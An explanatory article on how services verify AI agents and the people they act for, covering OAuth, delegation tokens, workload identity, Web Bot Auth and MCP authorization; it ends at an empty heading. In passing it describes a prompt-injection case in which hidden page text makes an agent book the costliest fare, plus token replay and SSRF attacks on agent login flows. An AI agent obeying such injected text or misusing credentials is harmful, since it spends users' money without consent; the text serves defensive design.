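# How online services verify AI agents and the people they act for

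## What does a service see when an AI agent calls it?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions to complete a task. Many of these actions are requests to systems run by others, such as an airline's booking system, a payroll database or a shop's website. Most of these systems serve only callers who have an account or a permission. An agent has neither of its own, so it uses authority delegated by a person or an organisation, and the system has to work out who it is dealing with from the contents of the request.

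An agent's request involves four parties. The principal is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and gets its authority from. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent, and is often not the principal. The agent makes the request, and the service receives it and decides whether to carry it out. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, that these terms do not make the software a legal person or settle who pays when something goes wrong.

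Suppose Dana tells a travel assistant to book her a flight for at most $400. Dana is the principal, and the travel company that runs the assistant is the operator. The assistant passes the search to a specialised search agent, which another company may run. The search agent, which Dana never spoke to, calls the airline's MCP server, and that server reads the airline's booking database.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to AI applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A developer who wants agents to use a service writes one server, and any application with an MCP client can then discover what the server offers and call it. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists three kinds of offering: tools, which are functions the model can call; resources, which are data to read; and prompts, which are ready-made templates. The airline's server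 might have one tool for searching flights and another for booking them. The July 2026 Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building clients and servers. Under that release, every request carries the name of the client application, but the client fills in that name itself, so it doesn't prove which application sent the request. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification makes access control optional. For servers that clients reach over the web, it relies on OAuth, the standard framework that allows a user to let one application use another service without handing over a password.

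### A shared key and a borrowed browser

The first example is an airline that issues API keys. An API lets programs use a service, and an API key is a long secret string that a program sends with each request. The travel company has one key, and all its agents use it. The airline can use the key on Dana's request to find the travel company's account, but not to identify Dana, because requests for ten thousand other customers carry the same key. The booking includes a passenger name, but the operator supplied it, so the airline has no evidence that Dana asked for anything.

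The key also doesn't prove that the travel company is calling. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that any person or program that obtains a static key can use it, and that such keys usually give access to the whole API. Companies use them anyway because they are the quickest way to get an agent working. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treated an agent as having its own identity.

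Suppose instead that Dana signs in to the airline's website and hands the browser to the assistant, which clicks through the pages as she would. The airline sees Dana's account, saved cards and usual laptop, but no sign of the assistant or its operator. Loosemore explains that a service may receive the same cookies, account identity and device signals in this case as it would from the person. Bot-detection software can sometimes flag the clicks as probably automated, but it cannot establish whether Dana asked for them. Loosemore advises treating a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action.

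The session also lets the assistant do anything Dana can do on the site, such as spend her loyalty points or cancel another trip. The $400 limit exists only in her instruction to the assistant, and the airline never receives it.

### What an OAuth token adds

OAuth was designed to solve an older form of this problem. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth, she would give the printing service her password. The service would have to store the password and would gain access to far more than her photos. To revoke that access, she would have to change the password, which would lock out every other application she had shared it with. People are now doing the same with agents, and NIST describes sharing personal and workplace credentials with them as a common pattern.

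OAuth defines four roles, and Dana's booking involves all of them. Dana is the resource owner, who can grant access. The travel assistant is the client, the application that wants access. The airline's MCP server is the resource server, which holds what the client wants to access. The authorization server, in this case the airline's login system, requests consent where needed and issues access tokens. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that the client presents to the resource server with each request.

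The assistant sends Dana to the airline's login page. She signs in there, so the assistant never handles her password, and the page asks whether the travel assistant may search for flights and make bookings on her account. If she agrees, the authorization server gives the assistant a temporary code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token. Some tokens are random strings that the MCP server has to look up with the authorization server. Others carry their contents inside them under a digital signature, and the contents might look like this:

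```json
{
  "iss": "airline-login",
  "aud": "airline-mcp-server",
  "sub": "dana-4471",
  "client_id": "travel-assistant",
  "scope": "flights:search bookings:create",
  "exp": 1796468400
}
```

The airline can now see both the customer (`sub`, the subject) and the application (`client_id`), as well as which system issued the token (`iss`) and when it expires (`exp`). The `scope` entry lists the token's two permissions, which let the assistant search for flights and book them but not access Dana's loyalty points. The `aud` entry identifies the audience, which is the service the authorization server issued the token for and the only one that should accept it. A hotel's server should refuse this token.

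The airline still cannot learn some things from the token. OAuth itself defines no scopes, so the operator of each authorization server invents its own. Unless the airline has created a way to express a price ceiling, `bookings:create` covers a $4,000 fare as well as a $400 one. The token records that Dana consented at some point, but not whether she knows about the booking now in progress.

It may also mislead the airline about the caller. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If the assistant hands its token to the search agent, the airline will read `travel-assistant` while a different program, perhaps from a different company, is making the call. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the draft revision of the standard, forbids such sharing. Only the authorization server, the client that received the token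 and the services that accept it may have the token. The airline cannot tell from a bearer token whether the client has shared it, so the draft recommends tying tokens to a cryptographic key that the caller must also prove it holds.

### Impersonation and delegation

In the browser session, the agent impersonates the user, and the service sees no sign that an agent is involved. Under delegation, the credential names both the user and the agent acting for the user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one token for another, makes this distinction. When A impersonates B, A is "indistinguishable from B" within the rights the token covers. Those rights may be narrow and may last for only one use, but the service still treats A as B. When B delegates to A, A keeps a separate identity, and the service treats A as B's representative.

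The difference in the token can be a single field, `act` (for "actor"), which the standard defines to identify whoever is currently acting for the subject. If the authorization server issued the search agent its own token, with Dana as `sub` and the search agent under `act`, the airline would know about both. Dana's token above has no `act` field. Its `client_id` identifies the application that requested the token, which is more than a browser session provides, but the token doesn't identify the program that presented it.

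This matters most after something goes wrong. If Dana disputes a charge and the airline's log contains only her account, the log supports the claim that she bought the ticket herself, and neither side can easily show otherwise. If the log also records the search agent, the airline at least has a place to start investigating.

### Four questions about one request

It is tempting to ask of a request simply whether it is "authorised". That runs together four questions, and a service can have a good answer to any one of them and none to the rest:

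1. Which software is calling?
2. For whom is it acting?
3. What did that person allow it to do?
4. Does the person know of this action?

An airline that can verify a cryptographic signature from the search agent knows which software is calling, but may not know that it is acting for a customer named Dana. In the driven browser session, the airline knows the customer but not the software. A token can identify both, but it doesn't establish that Dana allowed a particular action or knows about it. The search agent could book a $650 fare that she didn't allow, even though the token's scope covers the booking. It could also buy a $380 flight at three in the morning, which she did allow, while she is asleep and unaware of the purchase. Or Dana could watch on her own screen as the assistant cancels an earlier booking that she never told it to touch.

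Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, from authorization, which determines what the caller may do. Authentication deals with the software and, less directly, with Dana. OAuth is a framework for authorization. Hardt and colleagues stress that it lacks the parts needed to authenticate a user to an application, which a companion standard, OpenID Connect, supplies. Developers often treat possession of a working token as proof of who the user is, but the OAuth standard does not cover that use.

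There is no established term for whether the person knows about the action. Services rarely had to ask because, as Loosemore observes, the ordinary online service assumes that whoever is using the account is also making the request, and someone who fills in a form and presses the button presumably knows about it.

### Why agents strain the older arrangements

Software called online services before agents existed. For example, a script might download an airline's fares every night. But the script's developer wrote every call in advance, so an administrator can review the calls and permit only those. Dana's assistant works out its steps after she gives it the task. If no direct flight costs less than $400, it may try a nearby airport or two separate tickets, or look for a voucher in her account. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*,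 Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to give an agent only the access its task requires when nobody can fully predict what that will be. Broad access leaves room for damage, but narrow access stops the work or makes the agent ask Dana for permission repeatedly.

Otsuka and colleagues add that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a service that has verified an agent's identity still can't be sure what the agent will do next. The same is true of a human employee with a badge, but the employee works at human speed and can be held responsible in court, and nobody can run a thousand copies of the employee at once.

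Agents also create or call other agents. Dana's consent screen mentioned a travel assistant, but she has never heard of the search agent. Tabata (2026) cautions in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that connections in a typical MCP deployment may cross several systems and organisations, so it is not a simple exchange between a user and an application. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but several in a row poorly.

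The user may also be absent when the assistant acts. Along with an access token, an authorization server may issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens with the same permissions or fewer. This lets the assistant watch fares from Monday and buy on Thursday night. A mail program that fetches messages overnight works the same way, but it repeats one action that its user had in mind when granting access. The assistant may do something on Thursday that Dana did not think of on Monday, and the request's only link to her is her click on Monday.

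Experts disagree about how much of this requires new technology. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that designers cannot build identity systems for agents by extending those made for humans, and must start from first principles. NIST says the problems are decades old and that existing standards such as OAuth already handle many uses of agents. NIST's view is more convincing inside a company, where one administrator can register every agent and control every system it touches. But Dana's assistant is an outside agent to the airline, and NIST concedes that services open to consumers have a harder time because they have little or no control over the identity of the agents that call them. Booth and colleagues leave outside agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase of their project.

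## How can a service tell which software is calling?

A service can identify calling software by the name it gives, the network address it calls from, or a secret or cryptographic key it holds, listed roughly from weakest to strongest evidence. Even the strongest method identifies only a program or whoever publishes its keys, and the service still has to decide whether to trust that caller.

### Names and network addresses

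Almost every web request carries a user-agent string, a line of text in which the calling program identifies itself. A browser sends its name and version, and an honest search agent might send `FlightSearchBot/2.1`. The airline can compare the string with names it knows, but a match doesn't prove which program is calling, because a caller can write anything there. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that even honest agents have a reason to send an uninformative string. An agent that drives Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, may have to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly, even if its operator wants sites to know that it is an agent.

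The airline can also check the IP address a request came from, since some operators publish the ranges of addresses their agents use. An address is harder to fake than a name because the airline's reply goes back to it, so a match is decent evidence that the request came from a particular network, but weaker evidence of who sent it. Many agents run on rented cloud machines whose addresses belong to the cloud company, and Meunier and Major note that little links a published range to the operator renting the machines. When the operator gives up a machine, another customer may get its address. An operator can buy its own range, but that is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the addresses may have a bad reputation from previous use.

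### API keys and tokens tied to a key

The travel company's API key proves only that the caller has a copy of it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. This is partly for practical reasons, as the keys tend to stay valid for a long time and are hard to replace.

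Keys also require an arrangement in advance. A search agent that visits thousands of travel sites would need a separate secret for each, and Meunier and Major think keys can work only for selected partnerships.

Anyone who copies a bearer token can use it, as with an API key, although the token usually expires sooner. A sender-constrained token addresses this weakness by working only for a caller that can prove it holds a particular cryptographic key. The caller proves this by signing with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

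One common method is DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession. The travel assistant creates a key pair and, when it asks the authorization server for a token, proves that it holds the private key. The server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request to the airline, the assistant sends the token and a freshly signed statement containing the request's method, address and time. The airline checks the signature and compares the key's fingerprint with the one in the token. A thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it without the private key.

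This makes theft harder, but it doesn't stop deliberate lending. If the assistant signs statements for a search agent, the airline will still think the assistant is calling. An attacker who takes over the machine that holds the private key can also sign requests.

### Mutual TLS

TLS is the encryption behind HTTPS. In an ordinary connection, only the server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties a name to a public key. In mutual TLS, the caller presents one too, and each side proves during the opening exchange that it holds the private key for its certificate. The airline checks that an issuer it trusts signed the caller's certificate and that the certificate is still valid. It then knows that the caller holds the private key for that certificate.

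However, the other end of the connection may not be the search agent. Kasselman and colleagues explain that proxies, load balancers and API gateways often end one TLS connection and start another. If the airline has a gateway in front of its MCP server, the gateway receives the search agent's certificate and the MCP server receives the gateway's. The gateway can pass along the agent's name, but the MCP server has to trust the gateway to identify the agent correctly.

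Mutual TLS also depends on how carefully the issuer hands out certificates. If the issuer gives one to any program that presents the right password, the system still relies on a shared secret, but at an earlier step.

### How SPIRE checks a program before naming it

Workload identity systems handle that earlier step. A workload is, roughly, a piece of software running for some purpose, such as the search company's flight-search program. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for naming workloads and giving them credentials, and SPIRE is software that implements it. The WIMSE working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is standardising a more general version of this model.

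The flight-search program might have the identifier `spiffe://search-agent.example/flight-search`. Here, `search-agent.example` is the trust domain, meaning the systems that rely on one issuing authority, and `/flight-search` identifies the workload.

SPIRE runs a helper process on every machine. (The helper is called an "agent" in SPIRE, but it has nothing to do with AI.) When the helper starts, it proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider. Later, the flight-search program requests an identity from the helper through a local channel. Without requiring a password, the helper checks with the operating system which process is at the other end of the channel and collects facts about it, such as the user account it runs under, a hash of its program file or the container image it started from. If these facts match those an administrator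 has already registered for an identifier, the program receives a short-lived certificate or signed token, which it can use for mutual TLS or to sign requests.

Kasselman and colleagues call this kind of check posture assessment. They say one signal can be enough when the risk is low, and suggest several independent ones when it is high. An attacker who controls the operating system can still defeat the checks by feeding the helper false facts. And if an administrator registers a loose rule that accepts any program under a certain account, programs that should not have the identity will get it.

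A successful check shows that approved code is running on a known host, but not how the AI model will behave. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". They distinguish it from the identity of the model, which consists of its weights and architecture, and from that of the configured agent, which includes its system prompt and tools. The flight-search program may load its instructions after it starts and send them to a model on another company's servers without changing the program file that SPIRE inspected.

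Suppose the search agent reads a hotel page with hidden instructions to book the most expensive fare. If the agent follows them, its request will still carry a valid certificate. Kasselman and colleagues require developers to keep credentials where the language model cannot access them, so that hidden text cannot make the model reveal them. But the surrounding program will still attach the credential to a bad request if the model produces one.

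Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards, regulations and guidelines and rated only one entry, SPIFFE and WIMSE together, as production-ready, and only for identity. SPIFFE and WIMSE work best within one company. Before the airline can accept the search company's identifiers, it needs a trustworthy way to get the keys of that company's trust domain. According to the minutes of the IETF's WIMSE session in July 2026, the group's architecture leaves this discovery step out of scope, and a separate proposal was intended to cover it.

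### One signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth is designed for two parties that have never dealt with each other. It builds on RFC 9421, the IETF's standard for signing parts of a web request. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote the current draft of Web Bot Auth.

Suppose the search agent sends this request to the airline. The line breaks inside `Signature-Input` are only for reading, and dots replace the long encoded values:

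```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.airline.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:...:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://search-agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796464800;expires=1796465100;
    keyid="...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:...:
```

The brackets in `Signature-Input` list what the signature covers. `@authority` is the host the request is for, and `@method` and `@path` are the action and the location on that host. `content-digest` is a hash of the request's body, which here holds the search details. The signature also covers `signature-agent`, the address where the airline can find the public key. The values after the brackets are the signing and expiry times (here five minutes apart), a fingerprint of the key (`keyid`) and a tag showing that this is a Web Bot Auth signature. The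 search agent puts all these values into a standard text, signs it with its private key and places the result in `Signature`.

The airline then works through these checks:

1. It reads the three signature headers. If they are malformed, it can reject the request.
2. It confirms that the tag is `web-bot-auth` and that the signature has not expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours.
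3. It takes the address from `Signature-Agent` and looks for that address's keys in its own cache. If it has none, it downloads the key directory from a fixed location on the search company's site, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, and picks the key whose fingerprint matches `keyid`.
4. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key. It also hashes the body and compares the result with `content-digest`.
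5. If everything matches, it records the address of the key directory as the caller's identifier and applies its own rules, such as a limit on searches per minute.

The third step is unsafe if the airline stores keys by fingerprint alone. Suppose a dishonest agent has previously given the airline a key from `bad-agent.example`. The agent could then sign with that key while naming `search-agent.example` as its address. The airline would find the key in its cache, accept the signature and attribute the request to the search company. The search company could not notice or prevent this, because the airline would never contact its directory. The draft therefore requires verifiers to look up the address and the key as a pair.

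The agent in the example also signs more than the draft requires. Besides the signature's own parameters and the `signature-agent` entry, an agent has to cover only the host or the full address. If it covers only the host, anyone who captures the request can reuse the signature on that host with a different path or body until the signature expires. Meunier and Major left the body out of the minimum because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and a required hash would force agents to hold back data they could otherwise stream. That is reasonable for a crawler, but for bookings the airline should require the body hash and a one-time value, and the protocol lets it request a new signature.

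A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at `search-agent.example` signed those parts of the request. It doesn't show whether the operator is honest, whether Dana exists or what she allowed. An operator that the airline blocks can register a new domain and return the next day. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them from one visit to the next. An operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because its address stays the same.

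WIMSE uses RFC 9421 in its own way between workloads. It is stricter than Web Bot Auth because it requires a signature over the method, the path, the body hash and the workload's identity token. At the July session, Yaron Sheffer, who presented the WIMSE draft, told a participant that the two efforts were not aligned. For now, a developer may have to support both.

### Who decides which signatures count?

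Once an airline knows that `search-agent.example` is calling, it still has to decide whether to answer. A large airline can keep its own list of acceptable agents. A small hotel probably has nobody to do this and will use whatever list comes with its hosting or bot-protection service. One objection to the whole approach is that, because small sites rely on these lists, the few companies that maintain them could end up deciding which agents work on the web. A new developer would then need their approval before its agent could do much.

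An early *DRAFT Charter* for the Web Bot Auth working group said that the architecture should not create new "choke points" around the identity of clients other than browsers. The adopted charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, has softer wording about avoiding "architectural bottlenecks" and also commits the group to addressing the effects on the openness of the web.

The protocol has no central register, so anyone with a domain can publish keys and start signing without a third party's approval. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that operators also publish a "card" with their identity, their purpose and the rate of requests to expect. The proposed registry lists the fields a card may contain, not approved agents.

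The reply is right about the protocol, but the objection is mostly about what companies will build on top of it. Meunier and Major's draft leaves out how an agent earns trust. It also lets a proxy check signatures for many sites, which saves each site work and puts the company running the proxy in a good position to set the default. If the default becomes to block everything unsigned or unfamiliar, a new agent can be blocked even when its signatures are valid.

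These defaults will probably take shape before the standard is finished. The IETF approved the group on 23 October 2025 and set the end of April 2026 as the date for sending the authentication specification to its steering group. On 1 September the specification was still a working-group draft.

### One program, thousands of instances

The search company may run 5,000 copies of one flight-search program at once, each for a different customer. Engineers call each copy an instance. A signature from `search-agent.example` doesn't show which instance is calling, and neither does a typical OAuth client identifier.

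This question came up in a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups at IETF 127 in November 2026. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the discussion turned to the assumptions behind OAuth client identifiers. Flanagan adds that people in the field have not always distinguished clearly between a piece of software and one instance of it.

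In September 2025, *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2025) defined a workload as a running instance of software. By March 2026, Salowey and colleagues had changed this to software that may comprise one or more running instances. The search company has 5,000 workloads under the first definition but may have only one under the second. According to IETF notes from a WIMSE session held between the two versions, one participant argued that credentials need to distinguish between instances. Another asked how far the WIMSE group should go, for example whether to let a service ban a single instance.

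The distinction matters when something goes wrong with one instance. If hidden text on a web page hijacks the instance working for Dana, an airline that sees only the company's identifier must either block all 5,000 or let the hijacked one continue. The airline's logs also won't show which requests came from that instance.

*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes adding an identifier for the agent instance to the access token. An "attester" vouches for each instance and gives it an identifier that stays the same even if the instance changes its cryptographic key. The authorization server puts the identifier in the token and ties the token to a key that the instance holds. The attester can also report the main model in the instance's configuration, but the instance may send individual tasks to other models.

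An airline that relies on this has to trust the attester, which McGuinness expects will usually be part of the agent company's own platform. The proposal would therefore help an honest company and its partners trace a fault, but it gives much weaker protection against a company that lies. Blocking individual instances may also achieve little. According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, most agent instances last seconds or minutes, so one may be gone before the airline blocks it. The identifier is probably more useful for investigating afterwards than for blocking.

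Services can also confuse an agent with the other agents it starts. At the July WIMSE session, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use their parent agent's credentials, so every request appears to come from the parent. Tying credentials to a key that only one instance of an agent holds would make them harder to share. It would also make each instance's requests easier to link, which could help services track the person it works for.

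### The IETF's draft on agent authentication

Kasselman and colleagues propose combining these methods into one design for agents, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which adds no new protocol. Each agent gets one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE ID, and short-lived credentials to prove it. The agent authenticates with mutual TLS or signed messages, and OAuth controls what it may do.

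When Yaroslav Rosomakho presented the draft to WIMSE in July 2026, several participants supported adopting it. The main objection was to its premise that an agent is a workload. One participant said the draft conflated definitions. Another doubted that every agent is a workload and gave the example of a program that has only a client identifier and a secret.

WIMSE has since adopted the draft. The IETF's record, last updated on 9 September, shows that draft-ietf-wimse-aims has replaced Kasselman and colleagues' original. The working group now controls the text and can change it, so it is still some way from being a finished standard. The July version was intended only for informational status, so even when complete it would be guidance rather than a binding standard. Some of the documents it relies on are also unfinished. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, 2026) was still a draft in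 October, and API Evangelist found that the WIMSE architecture had been revised eight times since April 2024 and that none of the group's documents had become an RFC.

### An agent in Dana's own browser

All of these methods work best when the agent is designed to identify itself. An assistant that operates Dana's browser can reach the airline without identifying itself. Besides her cookies and account, the airline sees her home IP address and her browser's user-agent string, which is accurate because her browser is sending the request. The browser also makes the TLS connection as usual.

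Moving customers to a phone app doesn't necessarily help. Loosemore notes that some agents call functions inside mobile apps or use permissions that the phone's operating system has already granted. Agents that run in a cloud browser are easier to identify because their operators control the machines and can sign each request with a private key kept there. If an operator shipped the same private key inside software for Dana's laptop, anyone who installed the software could try to extract the key and sign requests as the assistant. The operator could keep the key on its own server and sign from there, but the assistant would have to contact that server for every signature.

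Operators may also choose not to sign. Perplexity, for example, did not want to identify its shopping agent to Amazon. Flanagan observes that agents threaten some business models when they compare prices and complete purchases without showing users ads or upgrades. Sites that earn money from ads and upgrades have a reason to block agents that identify themselves, which gives operators a reason not to identify them.

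This also makes it hard to measure how many agents identify themselves. A website can count the agents that sign their requests, but it will log many of the others as ordinary customers. The survey on shared API keys that Otsuka and colleagues cite covers the credentials companies give their own agents, not what those agents disclose to other people's websites. Loosemore advises services to prepare for both a future in which agents declare themselves and one in which many do not.

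## How does an MCP server check the token it is given?

An agent that calls a protected MCP server has to present a token. On every request, the server checks that an authorization server it trusts issued the token, that the token has not expired, that its audience is this server and that its scope covers the request. The Model Context Protocol's authorization specification of 28 July 2026 sets out these checks and how a client gets a token.

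### From a refusal to a token

Suppose Dana's travel assistant has never dealt with the airline before. It sends the airline's MCP server a request without a token, and the server refuses:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
    resource_metadata="https://mcp.airline.example/
        .well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
    scope="flights:search"
```

(The line breaks are only for readability.) The code 401 means the token is missing or invalid. The `scope` entry names the permission the request needs, and `resource_metadata` is the address of a short file about the server. The assistant downloads this file to find out which authorization servers the MCP server accepts. If the refusal doesn't include the address, the assistant tries two standard locations on the airline's site. If the file isn't at either one, the assistant gives up or uses settings it already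 has, as the Model Context Protocol's discovery rules allow.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, says this means the agent does not have to guess where to ask for permission and is protected from being tricked into asking at the wrong place. The file also contains the MCP server's address. According to the API company Zuplo, a client that followed the link in the refusal must discard the file if this address differs from the one it called.

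During discovery, the client takes a risk by following links that a stranger supplied. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a malicious server that lists `http://169.254.169.254/`, an internal address where machines at the big cloud companies can fetch their own credentials. If the assistant runs on such a machine and requests that address, it may expose the travel company's credentials. Clients that run on servers therefore need to block private addresses, including when a harmless-looking link redirects to one.

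The assistant next downloads a file that gives the authorization server's identifier (the issuer), the address of its login page and the address for requesting tokens. The assistant records the issuer, identifies itself and opens the login page in Dana's browser.

After Dana approves, the temporary code returns to the assistant through her browser, where another program might intercept it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes a stolen code useless by itself. Before opening the browser, the assistant generates a random secret and puts a hash of it in the login link. To exchange the code for a token, the assistant must send the secret, which the authorization server hashes and compares with the hash from the link. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires clients to refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

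The authorization server should also return its issuer identifier, `iss`, with the code. The July revision requires the assistant to compare this, character for character, with the issuer it recorded. Suppose the assistant also connects to a dishonest hotel that runs its own authorization server. When Dana tries to log in to the hotel, the hotel's server sends her browser to the airline's login page. She approves, and the assistant receives a code from the airline but treats it as the hotel's. It sends the code to the hotel, which can use it at the airline. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the assistant sends its secret along with the code. With the issuer check, the assistant finds the airline's identifier where it expected the hotel's, so it doesn't send the code.

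The specification only recommends that authorization servers return `iss`, so if a server neither returns it nor advertises that it will, the client continues without the check. A future revision is expected to require `iss`.

Finally, the assistant exchanges the code and the PKCE secret for an access token. Like the login link, this request includes a `resource` parameter with the MCP server's address. The authorization server should copy the address into the token's `aud` entry. Some authorization servers ignore the parameter, but clients have to send it anyway.

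### What a web address proves about the client

The flow above omits how the assistant identifies itself to an authorization server that has no record of it. OAuth was originally designed for developers to register each application by hand. *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* (Parecki, 2026) explains that this works for a company like Google, which can make developers register before they use its services, but not when thousands of MCP clients may connect to thousands of servers.

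MCP first relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client sends the authorization server its name, logo and redirect address (where it wants to receive codes) and gets a client ID in return. Anyone can register, and the server has no way to verify the name or logo. An attacker could register as "Travel Assistant" with the right logo, and Dana would see the same consent page as for the real Travel Assistant.

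Registration also creates records that nobody knows when to delete. If the airline deletes a registration that the assistant still uses, it shows Dana an error page but doesn't notify the assistant. To avoid this, clients tend to register again at every login, which creates more records.

Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) do away with registration. The client's ID is the web address of a file that its developer publishes:

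```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Travel Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_methods_supported": ["private_key_jwt"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://assistant.example/keys.json"
}
```

The airline's authorization server downloads the file and checks that the `client_id` inside it exactly matches the file's address and that the file lists the redirect address in the assistant's request. The last two entries allow the assistant to sign its token requests and the authorization server to find the public key. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), the IETF draft that defines the format, forbids authorization servers to follow web redirects automatically when they fetch the file, and recommends that they show the user the hostname from the client ID.

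An attacker can still copy the assistant's name and logo into another file, but that file will have a different address. If the attacker uses the assistant's real address as a client ID, the authorization server will send the code only to the assistant's callback page.

The July revision deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, keeping it only for authorization servers that don't yet support CIMD. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), a client should use an existing registration if it has one, then try CIMD, then dynamic registration, and ask the user for the details only as a last resort. CIMD also makes it easier to change authorization servers, because the address of a metadata file works everywhere, while a client must use registration credentials only with the server that issued them.

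As with Web Bot Auth, the domain doesn't show whether its owner is honest. An attacker can register `assistant-login.example` and publish a convincing file there. If the travel company lets its domain expire, the next owner can take over the assistant's identity. Parecki and Smith suggest that authorization servers show an extra warning to the first 100 users of a new client, or check how recently someone registered the domain. Parecki concedes that a server that accepts every address without any such policy is about as exposed to impersonation as before.

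Desktop applications are harder to identify. They usually receive the code at `localhost`, an address that refers to the user's own computer, where other programs can listen too. A malicious program on Dana's laptop could present the assistant's real address as its client ID, and the consent page would show the assistant's real hostname. The sample file in the MCP specification describes a client that could be impersonated this way, with only local redirect addresses and no client authentication. The specification requires authorization servers to show the hostname of the redirect address and recommends an extra warning if all the addresses are local. But Dana would see `localhost` and any such warning for the real assistant too, so they wouldn't help her tell the two apart.

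### A token replayed at a second server

The assistant must send its token with every request, in a header and never in the web address. A developer can easily leave out the audience check, because everything appears to work without it.

Suppose the airline belongs to a travel group that also owns a car-hire company. Each company has its own MCP server, but both rely on the group's authorization server. Dana lets the assistant hire a car, and it receives this token:

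```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.travelgroup.example",
  "aud": "https://mcp.cars.example/mcp",
  "sub": "dana-4471",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "scope": "bookings:create",
  "exp": 1796468400
}
```

An attacker who has broken into the car-hire server copies the token from an incoming request and sends it to the airline's MCP server with an order for a flight. The airline's checks come out as follows:

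| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Signature and issuer | Pass, because the airline trusts the group's authorization server |
| Expiry | Pass, because the token is a few minutes old |
| Scope | Pass, because both companies use the name `bookings:create` |
| Audience | Fail, because `aud` names the car-hire server |

If the airline checks only the first three, the attacker can book flights on Dana's account until the token expires, even though she only agreed to hire a car. If it also checks the audience, it rejects the token with a 401 error. The attacker can still misuse the token at the car-hire company, but can't use it at the airline.

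Tying the token to a key through DPoP would also stop this attacker, who doesn't have the assistant's private key. The audience check, however, works for ordinary bearer tokens too. But if the authorization server ignores the `resource` parameter and issues tokens without a usable audience, the MCP server must verify in some other way that a token was meant for it, or reject the token.

When a token is valid but lacks a permission, the server should answer with a 403 and list the required scopes. The assistant can then ask Dana for a broader token.

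The server must also connect each request to the right user's data. MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that keeps a half-finished booking gives the client a reference number, which the client includes in later requests. If the airline accepted the number alone, anyone who guessed it could change Dana's booking. MCP's security guidance recommends storing the booking under both the number and the user ID from the verified token, so that no one else can use the number.

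### Why the server must not pass the token on

The airline's MCP server may need another service, such as a seat-selection API that a different company runs. The MCP specification forbids token passthrough, in which the server forwards the token that the assistant sent to that other service, although this would be the simplest approach.

The forwarded token names the MCP server as its audience, so a seat API that checks the audience would reject it. An API that accepts it is skipping the check that stopped the replay above. Anyone who steals a token from the MCP server could then call the seat API directly and bypass any rate limits or other controls at the MCP server. The API's logs would also be misleading, because the token identifies the travel assistant while the MCP server is making the call.

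The ban also applies when the assistant gets a token from the seat API and hands it to the MCP server to forward. This would save the airline from setting up its own authorization, but the MCP server may not be able to read a token that another company issued, and then it couldn't tell clients apart. A thief with a stolen token could also use the server as a relay.

To call the seat API, the MCP server must act as an OAuth client and get a separate token from that API's authorization server. If the seat company needs to know that the call is for Dana, the new token must include that information, which is the purpose of token exchange.

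### An OAuth proxy as a confused deputy

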